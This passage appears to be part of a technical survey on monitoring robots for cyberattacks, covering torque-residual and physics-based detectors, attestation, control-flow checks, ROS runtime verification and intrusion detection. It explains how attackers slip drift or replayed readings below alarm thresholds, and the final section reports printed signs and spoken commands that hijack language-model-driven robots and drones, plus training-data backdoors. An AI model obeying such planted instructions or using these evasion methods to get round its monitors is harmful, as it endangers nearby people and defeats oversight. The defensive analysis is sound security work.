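The monitor's main weakness was drift. Each of the two drift attacks ran on four paths with three forms of the residual, and 14 of the 24 trials raised no alarm. The running total detected the attack in five of its eight trials, the plain residual in three, and the low-pass filter in two. In the worst case, the arm ended up 280.8 mm off its path without an alarm.

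If the reported angle drifts at a steady rate, the controller makes the arm move at a slightly wrong speed. According to the equation of motion, the arm needs hardly more torque to hold this speed than the correct one. The residual, which is the unexplained torque, therefore settles at a small constant value and can stay below the threshold while the arm moves further and further off course.

Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose little threat of physical damage, though they could still spoil the product. This is reasonable for impacts, because an arm that drifts 28 centimetres over several seconds doesn't hit anyone hard. The argument is less convincing for crushing injuries, since a slow arm could still trap someone's hand against a workbench.

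A simpler check, comparing each joint's target angle with its true angle, might have caught the drift. Janus assumes that the joint targets and the sensor readings are genuine, and the attacker falsifies the readings only afterwards, inside the axis computer's code. A monitor with its own connection to the sensors could therefore make the comparison, and a gap of 28 centimetres at the tool would be obvious. Longari and colleagues don't report trying this. The check would need some tolerance because a healthy arm lags slightly behind its targets, but it would complement the torque check, which is better at detecting sudden changes.

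### How far to trust the result

Longari and colleagues chose the thresholds so that friction and errors in the model would cause no alarm on any of the four paths. The simulated arm set off no false alarms on those same paths, but this is only weak evidence of how the monitor would do on other paths.

They also made each threshold rise steadily with time. For the plain residual,

threshold = 0.000108 · t + 0.000022

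with t in seconds. After ten seconds this is about 50 times its starting value. If t starts again at zero with each movement, an attacker who waits until near the end of a movement has much more room than one who strikes at the beginning. Longari and colleagues suggest that future versions adapt the threshold to each phase of the motion, which might remove this advantage.

They also recorded the torque of a real arm's six motors during normal work, compared it with the simulated torque, and found a residual about a thousand times smaller than their thresholds. This suggests that the thresholds could be much lower, which would catch more of the drift. But they did not attack the real arm, so their detection times come only from the simulation.

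Janus also assumes that the task is genuine, so it misses a rewritten program. According to Longari and colleagues, several detectors from 2017 to 2019, unlike Janus, worked only if the robot repeated a single task, and the owner had to recalibrate them whenever the task changed. This makes them inconvenient in a factory where tasks change often. However, a monitor calibrated for one task will presumably detect when the robot starts doing another, so it may be the better choice for an arm that makes the same weld all year.

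### Is it the sensor or the motor?

An alarm is more useful if it shows which part of the robot to distrust. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe RIDS, a monitor they built that tries to do this for wheeled robots. They tested it on a Khepera, a small laboratory robot with two driven wheels and three ways of locating itself: a counter that measures how far each wheel has turned, a laser scanner, and a camera system in the room.

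Suppose the robot is commanded to move forward 10 cm. If all three sensors report 6 cm, a wheel is probably compromised. If the wheel counter and the scanner report 10 cm but the camera system reports 17 cm, the camera system is probably compromised.

The hard case is one in which an attacker has falsified two of the three sensors so that they agree. A majority vote would then discard the only honest one. RIDS instead works through several hypotheses in parallel, each of which assumes that a particular sensor is honest:

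1. It predicts the robot's new position from its last position and its orders.
2. It compares the prediction with the supposedly honest sensor, and works out what change to the wheel commands would explain any difference.
3. It predicts the position again with the changed commands, and refines the result with the same sensor.
4. It compares this position with the other sensors. A remaining difference suggests that someone has falsified them.

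RIDS then picks the hypothesis that leaves the least unexplained. This works because wheels can't produce every motion. If the camera system falsely reports that the robot has jumped 7 cm sideways, no change to the speeds of two wheels can explain the jump, so the hypothesis that the camera system's reports are correct becomes implausible.

Before raising an alarm, RIDS applies a statistical test that accounts for each sensor's known noise. It raises an alarm about a sensor only after two consecutive readings fail the test, and about the wheels only after three out of six fail, so that a bump in the floor doesn't set it off.

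Guo and colleagues ran 11 attack scenarios and 9 journeys without an attack. The attacks included malicious code in the software, false positioning signals, a jammed wheel and a cut cable. RIDS detected all 11 and identified the affected part, even when two of the three sensors gave false readings. Detection took an average of 0.35 seconds for attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds for attacks on the wheels. Measured over individual moments, the false alarm rate was 0.86% and the miss rate 0.97%, and most of these errors occurred just after an attack began or ended.

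RIDS also estimates the size of the tampering. When the researchers shifted the reported position by 7 cm, RIDS estimated the shift at 6.9 cm. Such an estimate would help an engineer repair the system afterwards, and a robot might be able to subtract the error and continue to a safe place.

RIDS requires at least one uncompromised sensor and an uncompromised planner, the part that issues the orders and runs the monitor. Guo and colleagues assume that each sensor's software runs in isolation, so an attacker has to break into each one separately. Many robots aren't built like this. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, an attacker who took over the program that supervises the others could perhaps falsify all the sensors at once. If an attacker makes the false readings look like motion the wheels could have produced, Guo and colleagues expect RIDS to raise an alarm as long as one sensor is uncompromised,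 but it may misidentify the compromised part.

### Learning the model from test flights

Janus and RIDS need equations that describe the robot, which the maker usually has and an outsider may not. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, show how to get these equations from data. All four-rotor drones obey the same general equations, and only the coefficients vary, with weight, shape and controller settings. The researchers flew each vehicle on 20 short missions, recorded its commands and movements, and used standard software to find the best-fitting coefficients, though five missions were enough for one drone.

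Choi and colleagues call the fitted equations control invariants. The equations predict, for example, a drone's roll, which is how far it tilts left or right. The monitor squares the difference between the predicted and measured roll, averages the squares over a time window, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the window's length by measuring how far the model lagged behind the real vehicle in normal flight. For the same drone, the window was 2.6 seconds. They based the threshold on the largest error in a window of the chosen length.

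The tests covered ten vehicles, four real and six simulated, one of which was run with two different control programs. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 new missions for each vehicle and detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. On a real drone, the monitor took 0.1 seconds to detect false readings from the motion sensor, but 1.1 seconds to detect a corrupted controller setting, because the drone lost its balance only gradually. Wind speeds up to 25 metres per second, which is storm force, made little difference.

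The perfect score deserves some caution. In the published comparison of attack sizes, the mildest random attack gave the drone a false roll of up to 36 degrees in either direction. A monitor that detects this may still miss a steady error of 5 degrees.

The window can also let a small, persistent error go undetected. When it ends without an alarm, the monitor resets the accumulated error to zero and restarts its prediction from the vehicle's measured state. If the measurement is slightly false, the prediction restarts from a false value every few seconds. A cumulative-sum test does not reset on a schedule, so a small, persistent error keeps adding up as long as it exceeds the allowance.

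Choi and colleagues designed the monitor against attackers who interfere from outside, for instance by using sound to disturb a motion sensor. It runs inside the control program, which they assume the attacker can't get into. The equations would be just as useful if the monitor ran somewhere better protected.

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) applies the same general idea using "robust physical invariants". The researchers implemented it on two popular open-source controllers, for aerial and ground vehicles, and report that it was effective.

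A model fitted to one robot may be useless for another. When Choi and colleagues applied the equations of one drone to a different type, or to the same drone with other control software, the predictions were clearly off. Carrying a load also changes the robot. A 2 kg object held 70 cm from a joint adds a torque of

2 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 13.7 Nm

which is far above the 1 Nm threshold in the one-joint example. The monitor therefore has to know what the robot is holding, or the robot will set off an alarm whenever it picks something up. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each expected load, which is practical for a delivery drone but much less so for a household robot that might pick up anything. Legged robots have a further problem, since every footstep produces a large force that depends on the ground. The tests of Janus, RIDS and control invariants involved arms, wheels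 and rotors, so they don't show how well these methods would work on a humanoid.

### Power use and deliberate tests

All these methods fail if the attacker can falsify every reading they use. An attacker could record the sensor readings during an hour of normal work and play them back while the robot does something else. The replayed readings would fit the model because they came from normal work.

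An owner can counter this with a signal from outside the robot, such as its power consumption. A motor that lifts a 50 kg load at 0.2 metres per second has to deliver

50 × 9.81 × 0.2 ≈ 98 watts

plus losses. If the robot reports that it is standing still while a meter on its power cable shows an extra 100 watts, the report is probably false. The meter doesn't have to be connected to the robot's computer at all.

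Longari and colleagues describe a system of this type that Pu and colleagues published in 2020. A neural network learned how an industrial arm's power consumption relates to its movements, then looked for mismatches. It was the only earlier method Longari and colleagues knew of that could detect attacks on the controller whatever the arm's task. But they point out that Pu and colleagues tested it only against large anomalies, and that it gives little or no explanation of what is wrong. It may also miss small errors, because the meter measures the total power of all the joints, and an error in one joint that puts the tool 2 mm out of place may not change that total noticeably. Power monitoring is probably best at detecting large differences between the reported and actual motion, which are also the most likely to get someone hurt.

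Another defence is to test the robot at moments the attacker can't predict. Longari and colleagues mention designs that add a known signal to the commands as a kind of physical watermark. For instance, the monitor might make a joint wobble by a tenth of a degree at random moments and look for the wobble in the sensor readings. If an attacker replayed old readings, they would not contain it. Similarly, Choi and colleagues propose that drones occasionally switch to different control settings and fly a few manoeuvres whose results an outsider couldn't predict.

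Such tests reduce precision somewhat and cause some wear, and they work only if the attacker doesn't know the wobble. An attacker inside the controller can read the command for the wobble and add a matching one to the false readings. So the monitor must inject the wobble downstream of any parts that may be compromised, or read the response through a sensor that the attacker can't reach.

### Staying below the threshold

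An informed attacker will try to stay just below the alarm level. In the Khepera tests, Guo and colleagues found that to escape detection, a false shift in position had to stay under 2 cm and a change in wheel speed under 0.006 metres per second. They conclude that such attacks can't do much, partly because the controller corrects the errors before they add up. But the robot was travelling at only about 0.05 metres per second, so the undetectable change was roughly an eighth of its speed. A small robot in a laboratory can tolerate a change of that size more easily than a machine passing close to people.

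The drone could deviate even further without triggering the monitor. Choi and colleagues give its roll threshold as 91 degrees, but because their monitor averages squared errors, this probably corresponds to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees. A drone that tilts this much without correction accelerates sideways at about 1.6 metres per second squared and would move more than 5 metres in one 2.6-second window. Its navigation system would normally correct this drift, unless the attacker had also falsified the position data.

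In 2020, Dash, Karimibuiki and Pattabiraman described three kinds of stealthy attack on robotic vehicles that evade monitors based on control models and still disrupt the mission. So a deviation that stays below a monitor's threshold may still be harmful.

A threshold limits what an attacker can do without setting off the alarm. Many designers set it just above the noise of a healthy robot, which keeps false alarms rare but doesn't guarantee a limit on the damage. They could instead base it on how much damage is tolerable. In an anti-lock brake, for example, an engineer can work out how far a wheel may slip before the controller can no longer recover, and set the alarm to go off before that point. An attacker who avoids the alarm could then lengthen the braking distance somewhat, but could not make the system unstable.

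An arm can be stable, however, and still be 28 centimetres from where it should be. For precise work, the designer therefore has to base the threshold on the permitted error. Suppose a joint's control loop is intact and pushes back with 500 Nm for every radian of displacement. An unexplained torque of 1 Nm then moves the joint by 0.002 radians, or 2 mm at a reach of one metre, which is about the error that Quarta and colleagues produced by retuning an arm. If the job allows only 0.5 mm, the threshold has to be 0.25 Nm.

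But if friction on the healthy arm produces a residual of 0.4 Nm, a threshold of 0.25 Nm would constantly raise false alarms. The designer would need a better friction model, a more precise sensor, or measurements of the finished parts.

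## Detecting compromise in software and messages

An intruder who hasn't yet moved the robot leaves no trace in its motion, and the residual stays small when a healthy arm correctly carries out a malicious task. Checks inside the robot's computers can find some of these attacks. Attestation compares the software on a device with the software that should be there. Runtime verification compares events with written rules, and network intrusion detection looks for traffic that differs from the robot's usual messages.

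### Attestation

Attestation is a cryptographically protected report that lets an outside party, the verifier, check what software a device is running. The verifier might be a server that the robot's owner operates. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the robot a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. A protected part of the robot's processor measures the software by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
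3. The protected part signs the hash and the challenge together, using a key that ordinary software can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the hash with the value for the genuine software.

Without the challenge, an attacker could record a good reply, replace the software, and send the recorded reply later. Without the signature, malicious software could send the expected hash, which is not secret. If the ordinary software measured itself, a compromised version could instead hash a clean copy that the attacker had left on the disk.

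A robot runs many programs, so the measurement usually proceeds in layers. Code that nobody can change measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system measures each application before starting it. The device can combine all the hashes into one value H:

new H = Hash(old H, hash of the next component)

A verifier who knows the genuine components can calculate the expected value of H. If an attacker replaces an early component, H will differ from that value, and components that load later cannot practically change it back.

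Attestation covers only what its designer chose to measure. Quarta and colleagues spoiled an arm's precision by changing the tuning of one joint, which is a setting, so a hash of the program code alone might have stayed the same. Attestation can detect such a change only if it also measures the settings, and the verifier then needs a new expected value after every legitimate calibration.

### Genuine software under an attacker's control

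Suppose a robot passes its check at 8:00, when its programs start. At 8:05 an attacker sends one of them a malformed message, and a bug lets the message overwrite the address where the program should continue. The program now runs its own instructions in an order the attacker chose. Neither the file on disk nor the instructions in memory have changed, so a new measurement at 9:00 still produces the expected hash.

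*Privadome* (2022) describes a delivery drone that attests its system software when it boots and its applications when they launch, and acknowledges this gap between the check and the use. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) similarly notes that a downloaded file may be genuine when someone checks it and altered later. Measuring more often helps against attackers who add or replace code, but not against those who only change the order in which existing code runs.

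Control-flow checks test whether a program runs its steps in a permitted order. Before the software is deployed, engineers prepare a graph of the program's steps and the permitted jumps between them. A monitor raises an alarm if the running program makes a jump that isn't in the graph. The monitor can also keep its own list of return addresses, called a shadow stack, and check that every function returns to the place that called it.

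The monitor can't rely on the attacked program to record the jumps, because the program may falsify the record. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (Sachenbacher, Leucker et al., August 2026) proposes taking the record from the hardware instead. Many processors have a trace unit, which emits a compressed list of the branches they take. In the proposed design, separate hardware, which the processor can't access, reconstructs the program's path from this list and compares it with a model of the permitted paths.

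In one example, a login service should check a password and then a second proof of identity. An attacker exploits a bug to open a session without the second check, then alters the software's own record to hide this.

| | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| Normal login | Read the request, check the password, check the second proof, open a session |
| The attack | Read the request, enter the maintenance branch, write a log entry, run the attacker's code, open a session |
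| Record from the software monitor | Read the request, enter the maintenance branch, write a log entry, verify a maintenance token, refuse |
| Record from the hardware monitor | The same steps as the attack |

The software monitor also records a session without a complete login, but an operator could easily mistake that for a logging problem. The hardware record shows a jump to an address outside the permitted list, which is much harder to dismiss.

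Sachenbacher and colleagues have implemented parts of this design but haven't combined them. They report no measurements, and they worked through the login attack only on paper. Processing the traces also takes a lot of computation, so they would switch the hardware monitor on only when the software monitor flags something suspicious. This seems to undermine the design, because an attacker who can falsify the software monitor's record may be able to keep it from flagging anything.

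The design can also hold back the processor's output until the monitor has checked the path that produced it. On a robot, this could stop a malicious command before it reaches the motors. But if the check took 10 milliseconds, a joint controller that runs 1,000 times a second would be ten cycles behind. The delay would matter much less for an occasional order such as "drive to the loading dock".

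Even a perfect record of a program's path leaves some attacks undetected. Sachenbacher and colleagues cite control-flow bending, in which attackers do harm without leaving the permitted paths. On a robot, an attacker might change a stored speed limit from 0.5 to 3 metres per second. The program would still read the limit, compare the speed with it and send the command, in the usual order. A neural network also runs much the same instructions after an attacker alters its weights.

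### Attestation that continues after launch

Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity already produce layered reports about phone apps, but these reports cover only the software's state at or near launch. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to continue reporting after launch, while the app runs, on ARM processors, which are common in phones and small devices. The system, ARA, puts a small trusted component inside the memory of the application it observes.

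ARA needs a recent ARM feature called Permission Overlay Extensions, which divides one program's memory into separate domains. A register in the processor determines which domains the running code may read, write or execute. ARA protects itself in several steps:

1. The device's ordinary attestation measures ARA's loader, which then checks the hashes of ARA's other parts and of the application.
2. Before the application starts, ARA searches its code for instructions that could change the permission register, and replaces them with instructions that do nothing.
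3. Once the application is running, it can call ARA only through one fixed entry point.
4. ARA screens any request to the operating system that could give the application access to ARA's memory.

ARA is meant to prevent an attacker who takes over the application from reading ARA's keys or forging its reports. Joia Neto and colleagues base their argument for this guarantee on seven conditions, including that ARA's own services have no exploitable bugs. They also assume that the operating system's kernel stays trustworthy after passing its check. An intruder with full privileges, like the one in Laflamme's attack on the Unitree G1, might be able to alter the kernel, and then the guarantee would no longer hold.

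They used ARA to attest control flow. A modified compiler inserts a call to ARA at each jump whose destination depends on what happens while the program runs. ARA writes these destinations to a one-megabyte buffer, and each time the buffer fills up, it adds the contents to a running hash:

new H = Hash(old H, contents of the buffer)

A verifier can ask for a signed report at any time, but still has to work out whether the reported path was legitimate.

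Keeping the log in a separate process instead would force the processor to switch between programs at every recorded jump. In tests on eight standard programs, ARA was roughly 30 to 55 times faster than this approach. The Python interpreter took 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds with a separate process. The tests didn't include a run without logging, so they don't show how much ARA slows a program compared with running it unmonitored.

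A second test does include such a baseline. Joia Neto and colleagues used ARA to protect the key for decrypting a ten-minute, 2-gigabyte video. ARA added 0.13 seconds to the job, while separate processes added 8 to 12 times as much.

Chips with the new memory feature aren't on sale yet, so the researchers ran ARA in an emulator and measured its speed on an ordinary ARM chip, using a harmless instruction in place of the one that changes permissions. Their prototype handles only single-threaded programs, while robot software often runs several threads at once. They measured ARA's overhead but not how many attacks it catches. ARA is a promising way to keep the overhead of detailed run-time attestation acceptably low, but it needs a test on a robot's controller.

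### Turning a rule into a monitor

Attestation can confirm that a program is genuine, but a genuine program can still do something dangerous. Runtime verification turns a rule about events, such as messages and commands, into a small program that checks each event as it happens.

Take the rule that an arm may move only if a "guard closed" message arrived in the last 200 milliseconds. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In words, the formula is

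always: if a move command arrives, then a guard-closed message arrived at most 200 ms earlier

To check this, the monitor has to remember only one number:

1. At the start, it has no stored time.
2. When a guard-closed message arrives, it stores the time.
3. When a move command arrives, it subtracts the stored time from the present time. If the result is 200 ms or less, the command is legal. If it is more, or if there is no stored time, the monitor raises an alarm or blocks the command.

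Here is the same monitor on a legal and an illegal sequence of events, known as traces:

| Time | Legal trace | Illegal trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Guard closed | Guard closed |
| 120 ms | Move: message is 120 ms old, allowed | Move: message is 120 ms old, allowed |
| 150 ms | Guard closed | No message |
| 340 ms | Move: message is 190 ms old, allowed | Move: message is 340 ms old, violation |

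Because of the time limit, an attacker can't keep the arm running by cutting the sensor's cable or crashing the program that reads the sensor. Either attack stops the messages, and 200 ms later the arm loses its permission to move.

However, this rule can allow movement while the guard is open. Suppose the guard closes at 0 ms and opens at 130 ms, and a move command arrives at 180 ms. The monitor allows the movement because the last guard-closed message is only 180 ms old. To prevent this, the monitor should erase the stored time whenever a guard-open message arrives. A proof that the monitor follows its rule wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the mistake is in the rule.

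The definition of a move command also matters. If the controller sends a new joint target every few milliseconds, the monitor checks the guard just as often. If one command starts a five-second movement, someone could open the guard after the first second without breaking the rule. The monitor should use its own clock, since an attacker could put a false timestamp in a message.

### Rules for a robot that drives and grasps

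Several runtime verification tools work with the Robot Operating System (ROS), which Zhu and colleagues describe as the most popular platform for robot development. Despite its name, ROS runs on top of an ordinary operating system and carries messages between programs, called nodes. For example, a camera node publishes pictures on a named channel, called a topic, and nodes that need the pictures subscribe to that topic.

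The newer version, ROS 2, also has services and actions. A service carries a request and a reply. An action is for longer jobs, such as driving across a room. One node sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result.

ROSMonitoring is a tool that passes messages between nodes through a monitor, which checks them against rules. As Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, point out, earlier versions handled topics and services but couldn't follow an action from start to finish. The pair added this and tested it on a simulated robot with a wheeled base, an arm and a gripper. They wrote three rules:

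- The base may start driving only if the arm is folded or in a compact carrying pose.
- The arm may not start a new movement while the base is driving.
- The gripper may not start to open while the base is driving.

The robot's driving software and arm software are separate packages, and neither takes full account of what the other is doing. In one test, the robot was carrying a box towards a point five metres away and, after two metres, received an order to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor, but when the monitor was running, the order failed and the robot drove on with the box in its gripper. A second test, with an order to move the arm, also went as intended. In both tests the robot started in a permitted pose, so they don't show that the first rule can block an order.

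Blocking an action takes more care than deleting a message. If the monitor discards a goal, the node that sent it keeps waiting for an answer, so the monitor has to send a refusal. Once the receiving node has accepted the goal, the monitor has to cancel it, because blocking the progress reports doesn't stop the robot.

The monitor also takes time. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured this with a simple action that calculates a series of numbers. Across 7,600 combinations of settings, the monitored version typically took 6.5 times as long. In the largest test, 400 goals took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, or about 20 milliseconds extra per goal. The checker approved every event without evaluating a rule, so real rules might add more. Someone sending a robot across a room wouldn't notice a 20-millisecond delay, but it is too long for every command to a joint controller.

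These tests involved conflicting orders, not an attacker trying to evade the monitor. ROSMonitoring checks only the messages that the robot's start-up files route through it, so on its own it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be "always invoked".

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, explains that run-time monitoring can handle larger systems than full verification but gives weaker guarantees. It also distinguishes monitors that check only past events from predictive ones, which forecast what the system will do next. Prediction is useful near people because a monitor for the rule "never come within half a metre of a person" has to raise its alarm while the robot still has room to brake. However, a wrong forecast can stop the robot unnecessarily.

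Rules can also cover the outcome of a task. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes thieves who keep putting cardboard boxes in front of a robot returning from a pharmacy, until it turns into an alley where they can steal it. The robot's software is intact and every message is genuine. Colledanchise suggests a monitor that raises an alarm if the robot doesn't reach its destination within a set time. If the trip normally takes ten minutes, an eleven-minute limit would cause false alarms whenever the pavement was busy, while a thirty-minute limit would give the thieves plenty of time.

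### What secured messages guarantee

A rule about messages is only as reliable as the messages it checks. If an attacker can send a false "guard closed" message every 100 ms, the example monitor will allow every movement.

ROS 2 can make it harder for an intruder to publish messages. It usually sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry standard with optional security functions. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools, also called SROS2, for setting up these functions. The tools issue each group of nodes a key and a certificate, record which topics the group may use, and encrypt the traffic. With the security functions on, a stranger's laptop on the robot's network can't publish a guard message because it has no valid certificate.

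Robots that use ROS 2 still commonly run it without DDS security, according to *RIPA* (2026), which examines attacks on robots that take orders from language models.

Even when the ROS 2 security functions are on, a signature shows who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its contents are true. The attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) alters messages before these functions act on them. It succeeded in all 200 runs of a pick-and-place task, 100 with the functions and 100 without. The robot carried out unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed the normal task.

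They then tested whether other software could detect the false readings. One check looked for impossible positions or speeds, another compared each joint's reported speed with its change in position, and another looked for the shared vibration of real joints, which are connected by the same structure. The false readings got past the checks in 87% to 100% of attempts, which is a bad sign for any monitor that relies only on readings from a computer the attacker controls.

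Attackers can also bypass the security functions by misusing credentials. In every scenario in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, someone with stolen credentials or a modified encryption library could read protected data or manipulate the robot. Attestation could help against the modified library, and *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) cites proposals to build it into DDS and ROS. A node would then have to show that its software is genuine as well as present a valid certificate.

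### Looking for intruders on the robot's network

Network intrusion detectors monitor traffic. Some look for patterns from known attacks. Others learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it, which may also reveal new attacks.

ROS gives such a detector useful information because its message formats are public. If a topic for wheel commands normally has one publisher and a second one appears, the change deserves an explanation. In *Securing Robots*, Rivera (2021) developed ROS-Defender, a firewall for ROS, and ROS-FM, which extends it with small programs that run inside the Linux kernel.

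Many commercial robots use private protocols instead, whose details only the manufacturer knows. General-purpose network tools recognise web pages, email and file transfers, and many attacks on them. On a private protocol, they can record the number, timing and addresses of messages, but they can't distinguish a message that turns a joint by 3 degrees from one that turns it by 30. Someone could work out the format, but the manufacturer's next update might change it and cause many false alarms. Encryption hides the contents altogether. The manufacturer is therefore best placed to build a good detector, although an owner may not want to rely on the manufacturer for this.

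The training data for detectors has a similar problem. *ROSpace* (Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) compares ten earlier public datasets and finds that they mostly cover ordinary computers and networks. One comes from a US Air Force base network in 1999, and researchers still use it as a benchmark.

Puccetti and colleagues therefore recorded data from a ROS 2 system that monitors passengers in a tram carriage through cameras. They collected network traffic, operating system statistics and information about ROS topics while they attacked the system from a laptop. Two kinds of attack gathered information about the system, and four were meant to overload or crash it. They planned 400 runs of each kind, with 30 seconds of normal operation before each run. The dataset has about 30 million records, 78% of them from periods under attack.

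They then trained two detectors. XGBoost learns from records that somebody has already labelled as normal or attack, while Isolation Forest works without labels.

| Detector | Attack records it flagged | Share of its flags that were false | Normal records it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 0.2% | about 0.6% |
| Isolation Forest | 89.5% | 5.7% | about 20% |

Puccetti and colleagues call the third column the false positive rate, but that term usually refers to the fourth, which can be calculated from their other figures. Of every 1,000 records, about 780 come from attacks and 220 are normal. Isolation Forest flags 698 of the attack records. Since 94.2% of its flags are correct, it must also flag about 43 of the 220 normal records, or roughly 20%.

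The difference matters because a working robot is rarely under attack. If it produces ten normal records a second, a rate of 0.6% means more than 200 false flags an hour. A usable monitor would have to wait for several flags in a short time before raising an alarm, which delays detection.

The 99.7% may also overstate how well the detectors work. The two attacks that crash or overload ROS nodes were short, averaging 51 and 24 records per run, so 400 runs of each produced only about 30,000 of the 23 million attack records. A detector could miss all of them and still flag more than 99.8% of attack records. The records were also shuffled before being split into training and test data, so the detectors had probably seen other parts of the same attacks during training.

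None of the six attacks sent a robot a plausible but malicious command, so these rates don't show how well the detectors would recognise one. In the tests, the monitoring programs ran on the server under attack, and some attacks crashed them too.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports an accuracy of 97.1% for RIDPS, another detector for ROS 2. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, so it doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. On the tram data, a detector that flagged every record would be 78% accurate. The same survey warns that detectors may do much worse on a four-legged robot unless their training includes its real missions, with stairs, slips, and switches between remote control and autonomy.

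### Altered code, a forged message and a stolen account

Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. An attacker who wants the medicines could alter the robot's software, send it a forged message from another computer on the network, or steal a dispatcher's password and use it to send the robot an ordinary order.

| Check | Altered code | Forged message | Valid command from a stolen account |
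|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Detects it if the measurement covers the altered part | Misses it, since the robot's software is genuine | Misses it |
| Control-flow monitoring | Detects jumps that the model doesn't permit | Detects it only if the message hijacks the program that reads it | Misses it |
| Runtime verification | Detects it if the robot's behaviour breaks a rule | Detects it if the message breaks a rule | Detects it if the command breaks a rule |
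| ROS 2 message security | Misses it if the altered program can still use its keys | Rejects it if the sender has no valid key | Accepts it |
| Network intrusion detection | May detect it if the traffic changes | May detect a new sender or unusual timing | May detect an unusual login |

Technical defences are strongest against altered code. The hospital can check the robot's software before each shift and refuse to hand over medicines if the check fails. The main difficulties are attacks that begin after the check and settings that change too often for anyone to keep a list of approved values.

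To defend against the forged message, the hospital should first turn on the message security that ROS 2 already offers. A rule can then stop some of the remaining attacks. For instance, the robot might unlock its drawer only if it has arrived at a ward and a nurse has presented a badge there. An attacker would then have to forge several messages that agree with one another.

The stolen account is much harder to detect. The order "take these medicines to the side entrance" comes from the real dispatch program, with a valid signature, and the robot's genuine software carries it out correctly. A network detector might flag a login to the dispatcher's account from an unfamiliar computer at three in the morning, but there is no such sign if the thief uses the dispatcher's own computer during the day.

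That leaves rules about what an account may order. The hospital could forbid medicine deliveries outside the wards, or require a second person to approve them. This would stop the theft even though every message is valid. But the pharmacy will one day need to send medicines out by the side entrance, so somebody will need an account that can grant the exception. The hospital should protect that account better than the dispatcher's.

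## Monitoring robots steered by language and vision models

To give a hospital robot a valid order, a thief has to get into a dispatcher's account. But if a language model turns sentences into the robot's orders, the thief may only have to speak near the robot or put up a sign in view of its camera. Someone could also plant an instruction in the model during training, months before the hospital buys the robot. The robot is then compromised even if every program on it is genuine.

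### From a sentence to a movement

A language model produces text in reply to text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust during training. It can't drive a motor directly, so engineers list the actions the robot can perform, often called tools, and describe each one in words. The model receives this list with the user's instruction and writes a plan from those actions, which ordinary software then carries out.

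Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how engineers connected a Google model to Spot, the company's four-legged robot, in this way. One tool sends Spot to a location and another takes a picture. One-line descriptions of the tools didn't produce the behaviour the engineers expected, so they had to add details such as how to choose the right camera.

If a robot is asked to cut an apple, its plan might be to find the apple, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, grab the knife, and cut the apple. A monitor can read such a plan before the robot moves.

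A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, the instruction and the robot's present state, and outputs a short series of movements without producing a written plan. The robot carries out the first few movements, then the model computes a new series from fresh images. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting when these models fail, puts their success rate at 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones. A monitor for such a robot therefore has to cope with many failures that no attacker caused.

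### Why the usual checks pass

A spoken command doesn't alter the programs or the weights, so attestation detects no change. If the command is to put a phone in a kettle, the arm needs the torque that its equations predict for that movement, so the residual stays near zero even though the task is wrong.

Malicious training data can also get past attestation if it puts a hidden instruction in the model before the robot's maker receives it. The maker then adds the compromised model's hash to its list of approved software, and attestation confirms that the robot is running that model. Attestation helps only if someone alters the weights after the maker has approved them.

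UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research on printed text that a robot's vision model treats as an instruction. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives the results. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. With a misleading sign on the crowded roof, the drone chose that roof in 68.1% of trials, and in 92% in a second simulation. Attacks on DriveLM, a system for self-driving cars, succeeded in 81.8% of trials. The high success rates came from signs whose wording and appearance the researchers had optimised, and simple signs often had no effect.

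The driving model sometimes chose a turn that endangered pedestrians even though it still recognised them. In those cases, a separate monitoring program could have flagged the turn using only the pedestrians' positions and the car's direction.

### The demonstrations at Geekcon and Black Hat

At Geekcon, a security event in Shanghai, researchers took over a commercial humanoid with spoken commands. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, the hijacked robot passed the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that wasn't connected to the network. A robot then responded to a hostile command by walking up to a mannequin on stage and striking it.

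The team came from Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai. Its researchers later presented their work on the Unitree G1 at a German hacker conference, in *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu). The G1 uses a language model to turn speech into actions, as heise's *39C3* explains, and the researchers used spoken sentences to get from that model to the robot's underlying system. An attacker who controls that system can do more than give the robot a bad task, but checks on software and messages can then detect signs of the attack, such as a speech program issuing commands it never normally issues.

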